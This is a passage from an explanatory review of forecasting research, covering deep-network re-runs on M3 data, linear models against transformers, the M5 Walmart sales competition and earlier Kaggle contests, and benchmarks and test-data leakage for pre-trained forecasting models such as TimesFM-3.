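Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) returned to the M3 data in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, using networks trained across series. They used four designs from GluonTS, Amazon's forecasting toolkit: DeepAR (a recurrent network), a feed-forward network, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and WaveNet (originally built to generate audio). They trained each design 50 times from random starting points and took the median of all 200 forecasts. The main statistical benchmark was the median of the automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA forecasts, which equals their simple average because there are only two.

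| Steps ahead | Statistical average, 1,045 series | Deep networks, 1,045 series | Statistical average, all 3,003 | Deep networks, all 3,003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.91 | 8.55 | 8.35 | 8.35 |
| 1–6 | 8.93 | 8.83 | 11.43 | 10.95 |
| 7–12 | 10.31 | 9.90 | 12.75 | 12.03 |
| 13–18 | 13.66 | 12.50 | 16.80 | 15.36 |
| All | 10.97 | 10.41 | 13.04 | 12.27 |

On the 1,045 series from the 2018 study, the networks' overall sMAPE was 5% lower than the statistical average's, and their MASE was 2% lower. On all 3,003 series, their sMAPE was 6% lower than that of the two-method average and 9% lower than Comb's 13.51. Their lead over the best statistical method in the comparison was 3.5%. Repeating the test with the forecast origin moved gave a similar result.

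On the 1,045 series, the four designs together beat the statistical average, which is itself a combination of simple methods. None of the four did so alone, even though each design's forecast was already the median of 50 runs. A well-chosen pair was almost as accurate as all four. DeepAR and the feed-forward network together had an sMAPE of 12.25 on all the series. Averaging therefore helped both the simple methods and the complex ones.

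The networks had one of their largest leads, 7.3%, on yearly data, even though some of those series had only 14 observations. This fits the theory of pooling, but would be hard to explain if each model needed a long history of its own.

### Why the lead grew with the horizon

On the 1,045 monthly series, the networks were 8% less accurate than the statistical average one month ahead and 8% more accurate 18 months ahead. *ModelRadar* (2025) cites an early comparison in which a neural network likewise did better at long horizons and ARIMA at short ones.

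Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the networks did better at long horizons because of their training objective. Forecasters usually choose the parameters of exponential smoothing and ARIMA to minimise the error one step ahead, whereas the networks were trained on all 18 steps at once. The team tested this by fitting Holt's method to the same series in both ways. The version fitted to all 18 steps was more accurate at long horizons but less accurate at short ones. Holt's method involves no machine learning, so forecasters may be able to get part of the networks' long-range advantage by fitting a simple method to the horizon they care about.

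That change of objective did not help the networks in the 2018 study. A network trained on a single series to produce all 18 forecasts at once had an sMAPE of 13.49, compared with 12.29 for one that forecast a month at a time and used its earlier forecasts as inputs. A network with 18 outputs has many more weights, and one short series may not provide enough data to learn them.

### The cost of the improvement

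Fitting the two statistical methods to the 1,045 series and forecasting with them took 78 minutes, while the 200 networks took about 14 days of computing. Searching for good settings took another 7,289 hours (about 300 days) of machine time, although a team can spread this work over many machines. About 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200 and taken roughly a third of the training time.

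Whether a 5% lower error justifies training and tuning a network depends on what the forecasts are for. A company can reuse a trained network for many forecasts and does not need to search for new settings each month. For a few hundred series with modest stakes, the average of two statistical methods is clearly the better choice.

### Did pooling or the networks bring the gain?

The statistical methods in the re-run were local and the networks were global, so the comparison changed both the type of model and whether it learned across series. Makridakis and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by adding a pooled linear regression. Its sMAPE on all the series was 16.99, worse than Naive2's 15.46. They concluded that a single linear rule cannot handle the mixture of seasonal patterns in quarterly and monthly data.

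This conflicts with Montero-Manso and Hyndman's results, in which pooled regressions beat local methods on most datasets. The number of past values may explain some of the conflict. The re-run gave the regression as many past values as it had steps to forecast, exactly two years for quarterly series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that accuracy often stalls or drops when the number of past values is an exact multiple of the seasonal cycle, and recovers beyond it. But the regression's quarterly sMAPE was 17.5, against 9.95 for Naive2, a gap that seems too large for the number of past values alone to explain. Together, the two studies show that pooling by itself does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

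### Linear models against transformers

In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a more elaborate network improves forecasts when there is plenty of data. They compared a linear model with five existing transformers designed for long-range forecasts, often hundreds of steps ahead. The nine test datasets included electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates.

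The linear model forecasts each future step as a separate weighted sum of past values. Forecasting 96 steps from 96 past values takes $96\times96=9{,}216$ weights, which every series in the dataset shares. One variant, DLinear, splits the series into a moving average and a remainder and applies a linear model to each. Another, NLinear, subtracts the last observation from every input and adds it back to the forecast, so that a change in the level of the series reduces accuracy less.

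On hourly electricity use, the linear model's squared error was 27% lower than the best transformer's at 96 hours ahead and 17% lower at 720 hours. On data from electrical equipment, the linear model's error was less than 1% lower at 96 hours. On exchange rates, repeating the last value beat all five transformers, and its error at 96 days was about 45% lower than the best transformer's.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that earlier papers had compared the transformers with weak baselines. Those baselines forecast one step at a time and used each forecast as an input to the next, so their errors accumulated. The transformers and the new linear model both forecast all the steps at once. Most of the transformers also did not improve when given a longer history, which suggests that they were not learning much from the order of the observations.

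The result shows that a more complex design can fail to improve forecasts. It isn't evidence for choosing averages of smoothing methods over machine learning, because the winning model had thousands of weights, learned from all the series together. *Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?* cites similar work from 2021, in which boosted trees with simple inputs matched or beat deep networks on standard benchmarks.

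*An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) reports that DLinear and NLinear have become widely used baselines. It also describes later tests in which a separate linear model for each series did better on some datasets, usually those with more series or more complicated patterns. Most of these series have thousands of observations, so a local model can estimate its weights well and pooling helps it less.

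### Recent repeats and the older results

A small repeat from October 2026 is consistent with the 2018 study. *4Cast Lab* (2026) compares forecasting software on 59 monthly M4 series, using default settings. The tree-based methods had MASEs between 1.49 and 1.83 and were less accurate than the statistical ones. The gap is partly due to data preparation. Trees cannot continue a trend in raw values, and 4Cast Lab left users to switch to changes between observations, whereas the statistical software did this automatically.

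*The Simulacrum* cites a study in which well-prepared data allowed simple ARIMA models to match or beat much newer, pre-trained forecasting models on the Monash archive.

The 2018 result therefore still holds for flexible models fitted separately to short series. It no longer holds for machine learning in general, even on M3, where pooled networks have since beaten Comb. The finding that machine learning improves with longer histories agrees with the theory, but Cerqueira and colleagues' 90 series are too few to establish a threshold length. Zeng and colleagues' result holds for the five transformers they tested, and it means that any newer design needs to be compared with a linear model.

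### The risk of known test data

Researchers who test methods on old data can see the actual outcomes, so they can try many versions of a method and report the one that scores best. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions, and luck moves each version's test score by a standard deviation of 1%. If the luck is independent, the best-scoring version will appear, on average, about 1.9% better than it really is. Versions of one method tend to be lucky on the same series, which reduces the effect, but many published improvements are no larger than 1.9%.

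In the 2018 study, Makridakis and colleagues chose how to prepare the networks' data by comparing accuracy in the test period. This favoured the networks, but they still lost. Montero-Manso and Hyndman plotted test errors for every possible number of past values. The plots show how accuracy changes with that number, but a forecaster would have had to choose it before seeing those errors. The deep-learning re-run was more careful because it tuned its networks on the last part of the training data, but its designers already knew from earlier work on M3 and M4 that pooling and combining networks were promising.

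Pooling can also leak future information into training when series cover different periods, as they do in M3. One series' training data may include months from another's test period. A global network could then be trained on data from a recession and tested on forecasting that same recession, a problem local methods don't have. Training only on data from before each forecast date would prevent this.

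Like M4, re-runs on M3 leave out prices, promotions and other outside information. *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* points out that the Makridakis competitions and similar ones have not systematically tested the effect of outside variables, or forecasts of several related series together.

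## Retail competitions with related series and extra data: M5 and Kaggle

Entrants to M5, which ran from March to June 2020, received related series with dates, prices and events, whereas M4's entrants had received little more than the past values of unrelated series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report the results in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. The series are Walmart's daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten US stores from 2011 to 2016. Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes, hosted the competition, and 5,507 teams took part.

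### The M5 data and score

Each product in each store has its own series, for a total of 30,490, many with long runs of zeros. Adding these up by product, department, category, store and state, and into total sales, brings the total to 42,840 series across 12 levels. Entrants also received weekly prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the dates on which each state's stores accepted food benefits from SNAP, a federal programme for low-income families.

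Teams had to forecast sales 28 days ahead. Until the end of May, a public leaderboard showed them how accurate their forecasts were for one hidden 28-day period. The organisers then released those sales, and teams forecast the next 28 days without feedback. Teams submitted only the product-store forecasts, and the organisers added them up to get forecasts for the other levels.

The score was an average of RMSSE, the squared-error measure described earlier, with each series weighted by its recent revenue. Every level had the same total weight, so the single series of total sales counted for as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

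### A large win that few teams shared

The winner scored 0.520. The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks scored 0.671, so the winner's error was 22.4% lower. That benchmark fitted exponential smoothing automatically to each product-store series and added up the forecasts. The top 50 teams all beat it by more than 14%, but only 415 teams (7.5%) beat it at all. More than half the teams did worse than the naive forecast.

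| Level | Series | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% lower |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% lower |
| Department within store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% lower |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% lower |
| Product within state | 9,147 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% lower |
| Product within store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% lower |
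| Average of all 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% lower |

The rest of the top 50 had the same pattern, beating exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for total sales and about 3% at the three product levels. The nine upper levels contain only 154 series but account for about 94% of the winner's improvement in the overall score.

Averages of simple methods did not do well in M5. The average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, both fitted to the product-store series, had an error of 0.723, which was worse than exponential smoothing alone because ARIMA's error was 0.908. The best simple average combined two versions of exponential smoothing, one that added up product forecasts and one that split a forecast of total sales among the products. Its error was 0.682, and the winner's was 24% lower.

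Machine learning did not guarantee a good result either. The organisers' own neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees, scored between 0.961 and 1.065. All were much less accurate than exponential smoothing, the worst by 59%.

### Why small gains add up

The winner's forecasts for single products in single stores were only 3% more accurate than the benchmark's, but their sum was 53% more accurate. This is because the error variance of a total includes the covariances between every pair of errors, as Ma and Fildes (2021) explain in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*. The same is true of an average of forecasts.

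With thousands of products, the covariances can add up to far more than the variances, even when each covariance is tiny. Suppose 10,000 products each have an error variance of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01. The variances add up to 10,000 and the covariances to about 1,000,000. A forecaster who removes the shared part of the error, for instance by anticipating a holiday that affects every product, reduces each product's typical error by only 0.5% but reduces the typical error in total sales by about 90%.

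There is also less to gain at the product level, because much of the variation there is random. Suppose a product's daily sales vary independently around a constant mean with variance $\sigma^2$. A forecaster who knows the mean has an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, while the naive forecast, which RMSSE uses to scale errors, has $2\sigma^2$. Even perfect knowledge of the mean would therefore score $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. Real sales are not this simple, but a 3% reduction in total error can be a larger share of the avoidable error.

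Methods designed for sales with many zeros did not help much. Croston's method, the standard one, forecasts the size of each sale and the time between sales separately, then divides the first by the second. It scored 0.926 at the product-store level, slightly worse than ordinary exponential smoothing. At the higher levels it was much worse, because it does not model weekly patterns.

### How boosted trees forecast sales

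Most of the leading teams used LightGBM, a free software package for boosted trees. To use it, a forecaster turns the sales history into a table with one row for each product in each store on each day. The last column is the number the trees are trained to predict, as in this invented example.

| Product and store | Weekday | Sales 28 days earlier | Price compared with usual | Event | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
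| Cereal, store 1 | Saturday | 6 | 100% | None | 7 |
| Cereal, store 1 | Sunday | 8 | 80% | None | 15 |
| Batteries, store 2 | Sunday | 0 | 100% | Super Bowl | 1 |

Forecasting is now an ordinary regression problem. One tree might first separate the rows where the price is below 90% of its usual level, then separate weekends from weekdays. The model uses the same trees for every product in the table, so it can learn the effect of a price cut from thousands of cases and apply it to a product that has never been discounted.

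A forecaster predicting daily sales for the next 28 days knows the previous day's sales only for the first day. A direct model uses only inputs that are known when the forecast is made, such as sales at least 28 days before the day being predicted. A recursive model uses each day's forecast as an input for the next day, which gives it more recent information but lets errors accumulate.

Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), most of them at Amazon, explain in *Forecasting with trees* why the method suited the competition. Multiplying an input by a constant does not change the trees, whereas neural networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. LightGBM also accepts missing values and categories such as store names, and it trains quickly, so teams could spend their time improving the inputs. Its default settings are good enough that an entry with very little input preparation came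 59th.

A company with more time might find a better method than boosted trees. Amazon used random forests in the early 2010s to forecast demand for new products and later replaced them with neural networks. Januschowski and colleagues write that finding networks that beat the forests took intense research.

### The winning entries used simple averages

The winner was YeonJun In, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience. *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022) describes the method. It used one LightGBM model for each of the 10 stores, one for each of the 30 combinations of store and category, and one for each of the 70 combinations of store and department. Each of the 110 models had a direct and a recursive version, for a total of 220.

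A box of cereal in store 1 belongs to one store, one store-category and one store-department, so six of the 220 models forecast its sales, three direct and three recursive. The final forecast was the simple average of those six. Tests on the last four 28-day periods of the data had shown that the recursive models were more accurate on average than the direct ones but less stable, so In combined both kinds.

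The models minimised a loss based on the Tweedie distribution, which allows for many zeros and occasional large sales. For a forecast $\mu$ and actual sales $y$, the loss is

$$L(\mu)=\frac{\mu^{2-p}}{2-p}+\frac{y\,\mu^{1-p}}{p-1},$$

where the forecaster sets $p$ between 1 and 2. The slope of this loss is $(\mu-y)/\mu^p$, so the best single forecast is the mean, as it is for squared error. But the division by $\mu^p$ gives less weight to errors on fast-selling products. With $p=1.5$, a miss of 2 units has 1,000 times as much influence on training when the forecast is 1 as when it is 100. The fast sellers therefore don't drown out the thousands of slow ones.

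Matthias Anderer came second with LightGBM models that used prices and the calendar but no past sales. He made five versions of the forecasts, each with a different trend multiplier, and averaged them with equal weights. He chose the multipliers by comparing the summed forecasts with separate N-BEATS forecasts for the top five levels of aggregation. N-BEATS is the neural network that had beaten the M4 winner.

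Machine learning beat averages of simple methods in M5, but the leading teams still combined their models by simple averaging. The third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks and scored 0.536. At least six more of the top 50 teams combined models, mostly with equal weights.

Makridakis and colleagues later averaged five of the top entries, choosing those that had been best at one or more levels. This average scored 0.510, 2% better than the winner. They chose these entries after seeing the results, so a forecaster could not have counted on the same gain.

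### Where the gain came from

The winner's method differed from exponential smoothing in its pooling, inputs, loss function, testing and averaging. Other comparisons on the same data roughly show how much each difference contributed.

Pooling the series did not reliably improve forecasts on its own. The organisers' neural network scored 0.977 when trained on each series separately and 0.961 when trained on all the series together (lower is better). Pooling worsened the random forest's score from 1.010 to 1.065. These models received only the last 14 days of sales and, in the pooled versions, two summary measures of each series. They had no calendar or price data.

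Ma and Fildes had better results with pooled LightGBM models that used the winner's inputs. At the product-store level, the recursive version's error was lower than that of separate linear regressions for each series in all five test periods, by about 10% on average. The regressions used prices and the calendar but not past sales, so the 10% includes the effects of extra inputs and of a more flexible model. Training on all the stores together was about 1% more accurate at this level than the winner's method of training on smaller groups.

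Explanatory variables helped mostly with total sales. The organisers fitted exponential smoothing to total sales with and without two inputs: the number of states accepting SNAP benefits that day and whether there was a special event. The inputs cut the error by 25.5% for total sales and by 5.7% overall, but made almost no difference at the three product levels. For ARIMA, the overall reduction was 13%. Neither test included prices, which several top teams found useful.

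The weekly sales pattern mattered more than these two inputs. Automatic exponential smoothing, which can include a weekly pattern, had a 31% lower error than simple exponential smoothing, which cannot. Some of the gain over the weakest benchmarks therefore comes from modelling the weekly pattern, which does not require machine learning.

Changing only the loss function can have a large effect. Januschowski and colleagues ran DeepAR, a recurrent network, on the product-store series. Switching from its default error distribution, the Student-t, to the negative binomial, which is meant for counts, reduced the average quantile loss by 21%, from 0.440 to 0.347. The third-placed team, whose networks were based on DeepAR, had to program a Tweedie loss because the standard deep-learning packages did not include one.

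Many teams did not choose their best submission as their final one. In the final ranking, 415 teams beat exponential smoothing, but 672 would have done so if the organisers had counted each team's best submission. Some of these better submissions were only lucky, but many teams had probably relied too much on the public leaderboard. The top four teams, and most of the top 50, tested their methods on at least four 28-day periods.

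The fourth- and fifth-placed entries did not average several models for the same forecast, yet their errors were only 3% higher than the winner's, which suggests that averaging was helpful but not essential. Ma and Fildes found a larger benefit when they reran the winner's code on five test periods. The average of the six models had an error about 10% lower than the models' mean error. It beat the best model in two periods and came between the best and the worst in the other three. One of the six, the recursive model for each store and department, was about 1% more accurate than the average over all five periods, but the winner could not have known this in advance.

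### Six earlier Kaggle competitions

*Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020), written before the M5 results, reviewed six earlier Kaggle competitions that used business data. It compared the winners with the better of the naive and seasonal naive forecasts. The competitions used different error measures, so the percentages are not comparable between rows.

| Competition | Series | Winner's methods | Winner's error |
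|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | 3,331 | Statistical | 27% lower |
| Walmart sales in stormy weather, 2015 | 255 | Statistical | 30% lower |
| Rossmann store sales, 2015 | 1,115 | Boosted trees | 74% lower |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | About 145,000 | Neural networks | 27% lower |
| Corporación Favorita groceries, 2018 | About 210,000 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 60% lower |
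| Recruit restaurant visits, 2018 | 821 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 27% lower |

The naive forecasts are a weak benchmark, and the review doesn't include an average of exponential-smoothing methods to compare with the winners. Some entrants' simpler methods came much closer to the winners than the naive forecasts did. In the 2014 Walmart competition, the third-placed entry took a weighted average of the two nearest weeks from the previous year, lined up the holidays, and adjusted for growth and warm days. Its error was 4% higher than the winner's. An entry that used medians and Kalman filters, statistical models that update their estimates with each observation, was about 6% behind the winner on Wikipedia page views. A Kalman filter was 2.4% behind the winner on restaurant visits.

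The gap was larger for Rossmann, where promotions and holidays had strong effects. The best entry built around ARIMA and exponential smoothing came 26th, and the winner's error was 11% lower. Even the 26th-place entry used boosted trees to correct its statistical forecasts for events and weather.

Information about promotions, holidays and other events was useful in most of the competitions that supplied it. Weather and economic data added little. In the stormy-weather competition, entrants had the actual weather for the days they were forecasting, but the winner reported that it did not help much. Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that machine learning does better on detailed series that have many zeros or come with useful outside information.

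All six winners combined several models, although sometimes the benefit was small. Combining models improved the Rossmann winner's forecasts by about 5% over the best single model. The winner of the 2014 Walmart competition could have won with one of his models alone, which removed noise using patterns shared across stores and then applied exponential smoothing.

The review depends on what contestants chose to publish, and many did not describe their methods. M5 had the same problem, as Makridakis and colleagues call all of the top 50 methods machine learning but obtained descriptions of only 17.

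### Was the M5 ranking a lottery?

M5 scored every team on a single 28-day period. Ma and Fildes used the last five 28-day periods in the data to test whether the results would have been similar in other months. The table gives the overall M5 score for four methods, all based on LightGBM. The first two pool all the product-store series. The last one forecasts the sales of each department in each store, then divides each forecast among the department's products according to their recent sales.

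| Test period | Recursive model | Direct model | Winner's average of six | Department model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.617 | 0.534 |
| Second | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.632 | 0.631 |
| Third | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.509 |
| Fourth (public leaderboard) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.634 | 0.576 |
| Fifth (final test) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.518 | 0.567 |

On the public leaderboard, the recursive model was far better than the direct one. In the final test the order reversed, and the direct model's score of 0.510 would have won the competition. The department model beat the winner's method in four of the five periods, though only barely in the second, but was clearly worse in the final test. The fourth-placed team's method had scored between 0.509 and 0.656 in earlier periods, and the team was surprised to place so high.

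These swings come from the upper levels. For total sales, the recursive model's error rose from 0.213 in the fourth period to 0.537 in the fifth, while the direct model's fell from 0.565 to 0.188. Both models were stable at the product-store level. Ma and Fildes attribute the difference to correlations between products' errors, which change over time and which training does not account for.

They call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend that future competitions use several test periods. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, adds that contestants have a reason to gamble. They lose nothing by finishing 50th instead of 20th, so a volatile forecast with a small chance of reaching the top is worth submitting.

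The scoring rule made the order even less certain. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, measured how much rankings change between similar datasets. M5's measure gave less stable rankings than other measures, and weighting by price reduced stability for every measure they tested. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams on each series and gave all the series equal weight, the eighth-placed team came first, the original winner 13th and the original runner-up 47th.

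This criticism applies more to the ranking of the top teams than to the success of machine learning. Kolassa, who is sceptical about much of the M5 result, does not think luck alone can explain the repeated success of boosted trees, which had already done well in competitions with other retailers' data. In Ma and Fildes's tests, pooled trees also beat separate regressions at the product-store level in all five periods.

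But the top 50 teams forecast the same 28 days, mostly with the same software, so their results are not independent confirmations, and many of the teams probably benefited from the same luck. Ma and Fildes did not include exponential smoothing in their comparison, so we don't know how large the winner's lead over it would have been in other months. The 22.4% is best read as the result for one month at one retailer.

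*Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners* (Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, 2022) reports survey answers from 17 forecasting researchers about the result. Most did not think machine learning's success was a coincidence, but the reason they mentioned most often was the particular dataset.

### The case for simple methods

Kolassa argues that readers have given too little attention to the benchmark, exponential smoothing. Only 7.5% of teams beat it, although it is free and easy to run, and he suggests, as a provocation, that a new team should expect the same odds. The winner's forecasts had a lower squared error than exponential smoothing on just 58.5% of the series, and exponential smoothing beat all of the top five entries on 19.3%.

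The 7.5% success rate is a better measure of the average contestant than of machine learning. Most teams made only one submission, and 2,939 teams submitted nothing in the final phase. If all 415 successful teams were among the 2,568 that did, the success rate in that group was 16%. Kolassa accepts that many contestants may have lost interest, but replies that beating the benchmark still took more work than connecting standard machine-learning tools. A company that hires data scientists should therefore compare their forecasts with exponential smoothing before paying for a more complex system.

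The figure of 58.5% has a similar weakness. It counts a product that sells once a week as much as the total sales of the ten Walmart stores, and on slow-selling products no method can be much better than another. The competition's score has the opposite problem, because it gives total sales as much weight as all the product-store series combined. The product-store result, where the winner's advantage was 3%, is more useful to a retailer deciding how much cereal to send to one store.

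Kolassa also tested very simple probability forecasts for a parallel M5 competition on quantiles. One just used the quantiles of each product's past sales on the same weekday. At the product-store level, it was competitive with the top 50 entries.

Walmart may have been an unusually easy case for exponential smoothing. It keeps its prices low all year and relies little on promotions, whereas most retailers use many kinds of promotion, with very different effects on sales. Exponential smoothing uses only past sales, so it cannot account for upcoming promotions. Kolassa therefore expects models that use promotional data to have a clearer advantage at other retailers, which fits the large gain in the Rossmann competition.

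Better forecasts do not always change what a store orders. Suppose a product sells 3 units in a week, the shelf is empty, and the supplier ships only packs of 8. A forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6, but the store orders one pack either way. Kolassa looked at 929 products from a European retailer and found that only 18% could be ordered singly and that the most common pack size was 12. Accuracy matters more during promotions, when a store may sell many packs of a product and an error can leave it with empty shelves or weeks of unsold stock.

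## Tests of pre-trained forecasting models

The leading M5 teams trained their models on Walmart's own sales. A pre-trained forecasting model instead learns from a very large collection of other series, then takes a new series as input and forecasts it without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting. Such a model is an extreme form of global model, since the same parameters have to work for shops, power grids and hospitals.

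### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes Google's August 2026 model, a transformer trained on more than a trillion time points from real and simulated series. According to Ebrahim and El-Kotory, the real data include Wikipedia page views and Google search volumes.

The model first rescales the series, so that values from a village shop and a national chain fall in a similar range. It then cuts the history into patches of 32 consecutive values and turns each patch into a token, a list of 1,280 numbers. Eight years of monthly data make three tokens. A history of 24 values makes one, with the rest of the patch left blank.

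The tokens pass through 20 layers, which alternate between two kinds. In the first kind, each token draws on earlier tokens of the same series, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. With daily data, for example, last December's token could have a large weight in updating this December's. In the second kind, tokens draw on other series at the same point in time, such as sales of a related product.

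TimesFM-3 forecasts by adding blank tokens for the future and filling them all in at once. Earlier versions forecast recursively, one patch at a time. TimesFM-3 gives nine quantiles for each future step, from 10% to 90%, so the widest interval a user can get from them is 80%.

TimesFM-3 also accepts explanatory variables, including ones with known future values, such as planned promotions. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar model with and without explanatory variables on 30 tasks. Including the variables reduced the average quantile loss by about 10%. The loss fell by 43% on daily sales from Rossmann, the drugstore chain in the earlier Kaggle competition, but changed by less than 2% on weekly and monthly M5 sales. The variables made the forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks, so the model did not always ignore useless ones.

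### Standings on the public benchmarks

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench are the two most widely used benchmarks for these models. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks. It divides a model's error on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's error and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. fev-bench has 100 tasks, 46 of them with explanatory variables, and reports a skill score, the percentage by which a model's error is below the seasonal naive forecast's. The table gives results that Meyer, Sole and colleagues published in September 2026 for models used without further training. The fev-bench scores are for quantile forecasts.

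| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval quantile loss | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7% |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 385 million | 0.467 | 0.685 | – |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 | 46.7% |
| Toto 2.0 (largest version) | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 | 44.4% |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.485 | 0.698 | 47.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 231 million | 0.490 | 0.705 | 42.2% |
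| Seasonal naive | – | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

TimesFM-3 narrowly led the GIFT-Eval and fev-bench benchmarks, where its quantile loss was 6% and 3% lower, respectively, than that of Amazon's Chronos-2. It also led TIME, a benchmark that uses newer datasets, by 0.6%. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) regroups the tasks by features of the series. TimesFM-3 ranked first on at least five of the eight features in every set of tasks.

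The full GIFT-Eval leaderboard also accepts systems that choose among several models, combine them or train them further, and these rank higher. Thierry and Rochet (2026) report in *TW3Cast* that the top two entries on 14 September 2026 were agentic systems, which use language models or other agents to produce or select forecasts. The top entry, STRIDE with Synapse, combines several pre-trained models using weights that it adjusts for each forecast. Thierry and Rochet's own system came third out of 130.

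### Are strong averages among the baselines?

GIFT-Eval's standard statistical baselines are single methods, such as automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three pre-trained models each beat every statistical and neural baseline in its snapshot of the results. Averages of statistical methods usually beat the single methods too, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the pre-trained models would beat a good average.

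fev-bench does include one. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, tested a version of the four-method statistical combination that came sixth in M4. Its skill score for point forecasts was 16.4%, against 35.5% for Chronos-2, which means that Chronos-2's error was 23% lower. For quantile forecasts the error was 34% lower. Boosted trees trained on each task's own data also beat the combination on point forecasts, by 9%.

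Some of Chronos-2's lead comes from explanatory variables, which the statistical combination cannot use. TiRex, a pre-trained model that also does not use them, had a point error 16% lower than the combination's. The combination failed to run on four tasks, and the benchmark gave it the seasonal naive score on those. If the combination had done as well on these tasks as on the others, its skill score would have risen by less than one percentage point.

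The type of data probably explains more. M4 consisted almost entirely of yearly, quarterly and monthly series, but only 15 of the 96 datasets in fev-bench have those frequencies, and 46 are hourly or finer. Hourly electricity use has both a daily and a weekly cycle, but standard exponential smoothing can model only one of them. These results are strong evidence against relying on a statistical average for a broad mix of data, but they are less informative about short monthly business series.

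### When test data have leaked into training

A held-out test is fair only if the model did not train on the held-out values. This is hard to check for pre-trained models because their training collections are huge and the same public data circulate under several names. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 published models. Only 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data. For example, one set of Australian electricity data was training data for two models and supposedly unseen test data for two others.

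They also summarise an experiment by GIFT-Eval's creators with Moirai, another pre-trained model. One version was trained on a collection that contained 0.1% of the test data, and the other on one with no overlap. The version with the leak had a lower average percentage error, by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. The advantage grew with model size, from 4 points for the smallest model to 34 for the largest, presumably because larger models can memorise more. However, the two training collections differed in other ways, so the leak may not account for the whole gap.

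Information about the test period can leak into a model even if it never sees the test series. In a test on public transport in Madrid, researchers withheld all metro data and trained a model on bus, road and train journeys. When those series extended into the test period, the model's average error in forecasting the metro data was 43% lower than when they stopped before it. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, which is the most favourable case for a leak.

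Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, and had it forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Its average error up to 1 May, a period that included the crash, was about 190 points when the training data for the seven indices ran through 2020 and about 217 when it stopped in December 2019. The version with the later data did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May the two versions were equally accurate on average.

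Benchmarks mostly rely on developers to report any overlap between a model's training data and the test data. fev-bench replaces a model's score on an overlapping task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model, so developers gain nothing from training on the test data. Shchur and colleagues also excluded one model with too many overlaps and removed the ten tasks with a reported overlap for at least one model. The ranking did not change. But they do not count training on the same data at another frequency, such as daily totals of an hourly series, as a leak. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues argue that it should count, because the two versions have the same trends and shocks.

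*Chronos-2* (2025) states that the model's training data exclude the test portions of GIFT-Eval but include some of the earlier portions of the same datasets. The model may therefore have already learned how those series usually behave, an advantage it would not have with a company's private sales data.

One way to prevent leaks is to train only on simulated series. *The Simulacrum* describes a network that was trained on simulated exponential-smoothing processes and had a lower median error on the M1 data than all 21 original entrants. The other options are to test models on simulated series or on values recorded after their training ended. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested TimesFM-3 in both ways.

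### A simulation with 7,200 new series

Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 200 series for each combination of process and length (24, 48, 96 or 200 observations), and forecast the next 12 steps of each. TimesFM-3 cannot have memorised these series, because they did not exist when it was trained. It may still have an advantage on familiar types of process, because its training data included simulated series.

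One test compared TimesFM-3 with the seasonal naive forecast, Theta, automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA, and the simple average of the Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecasts. The statistical methods were given the true length of the seasonal cycle, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values.

| Process | What the series does | TimesFM-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | Drifts back towards a fixed mean | At least equal to ARIMA's |
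| ARMA(1,1) | The same, with shocks that last slightly longer | Equal to ARIMA's, except slightly worse at 200 observations |
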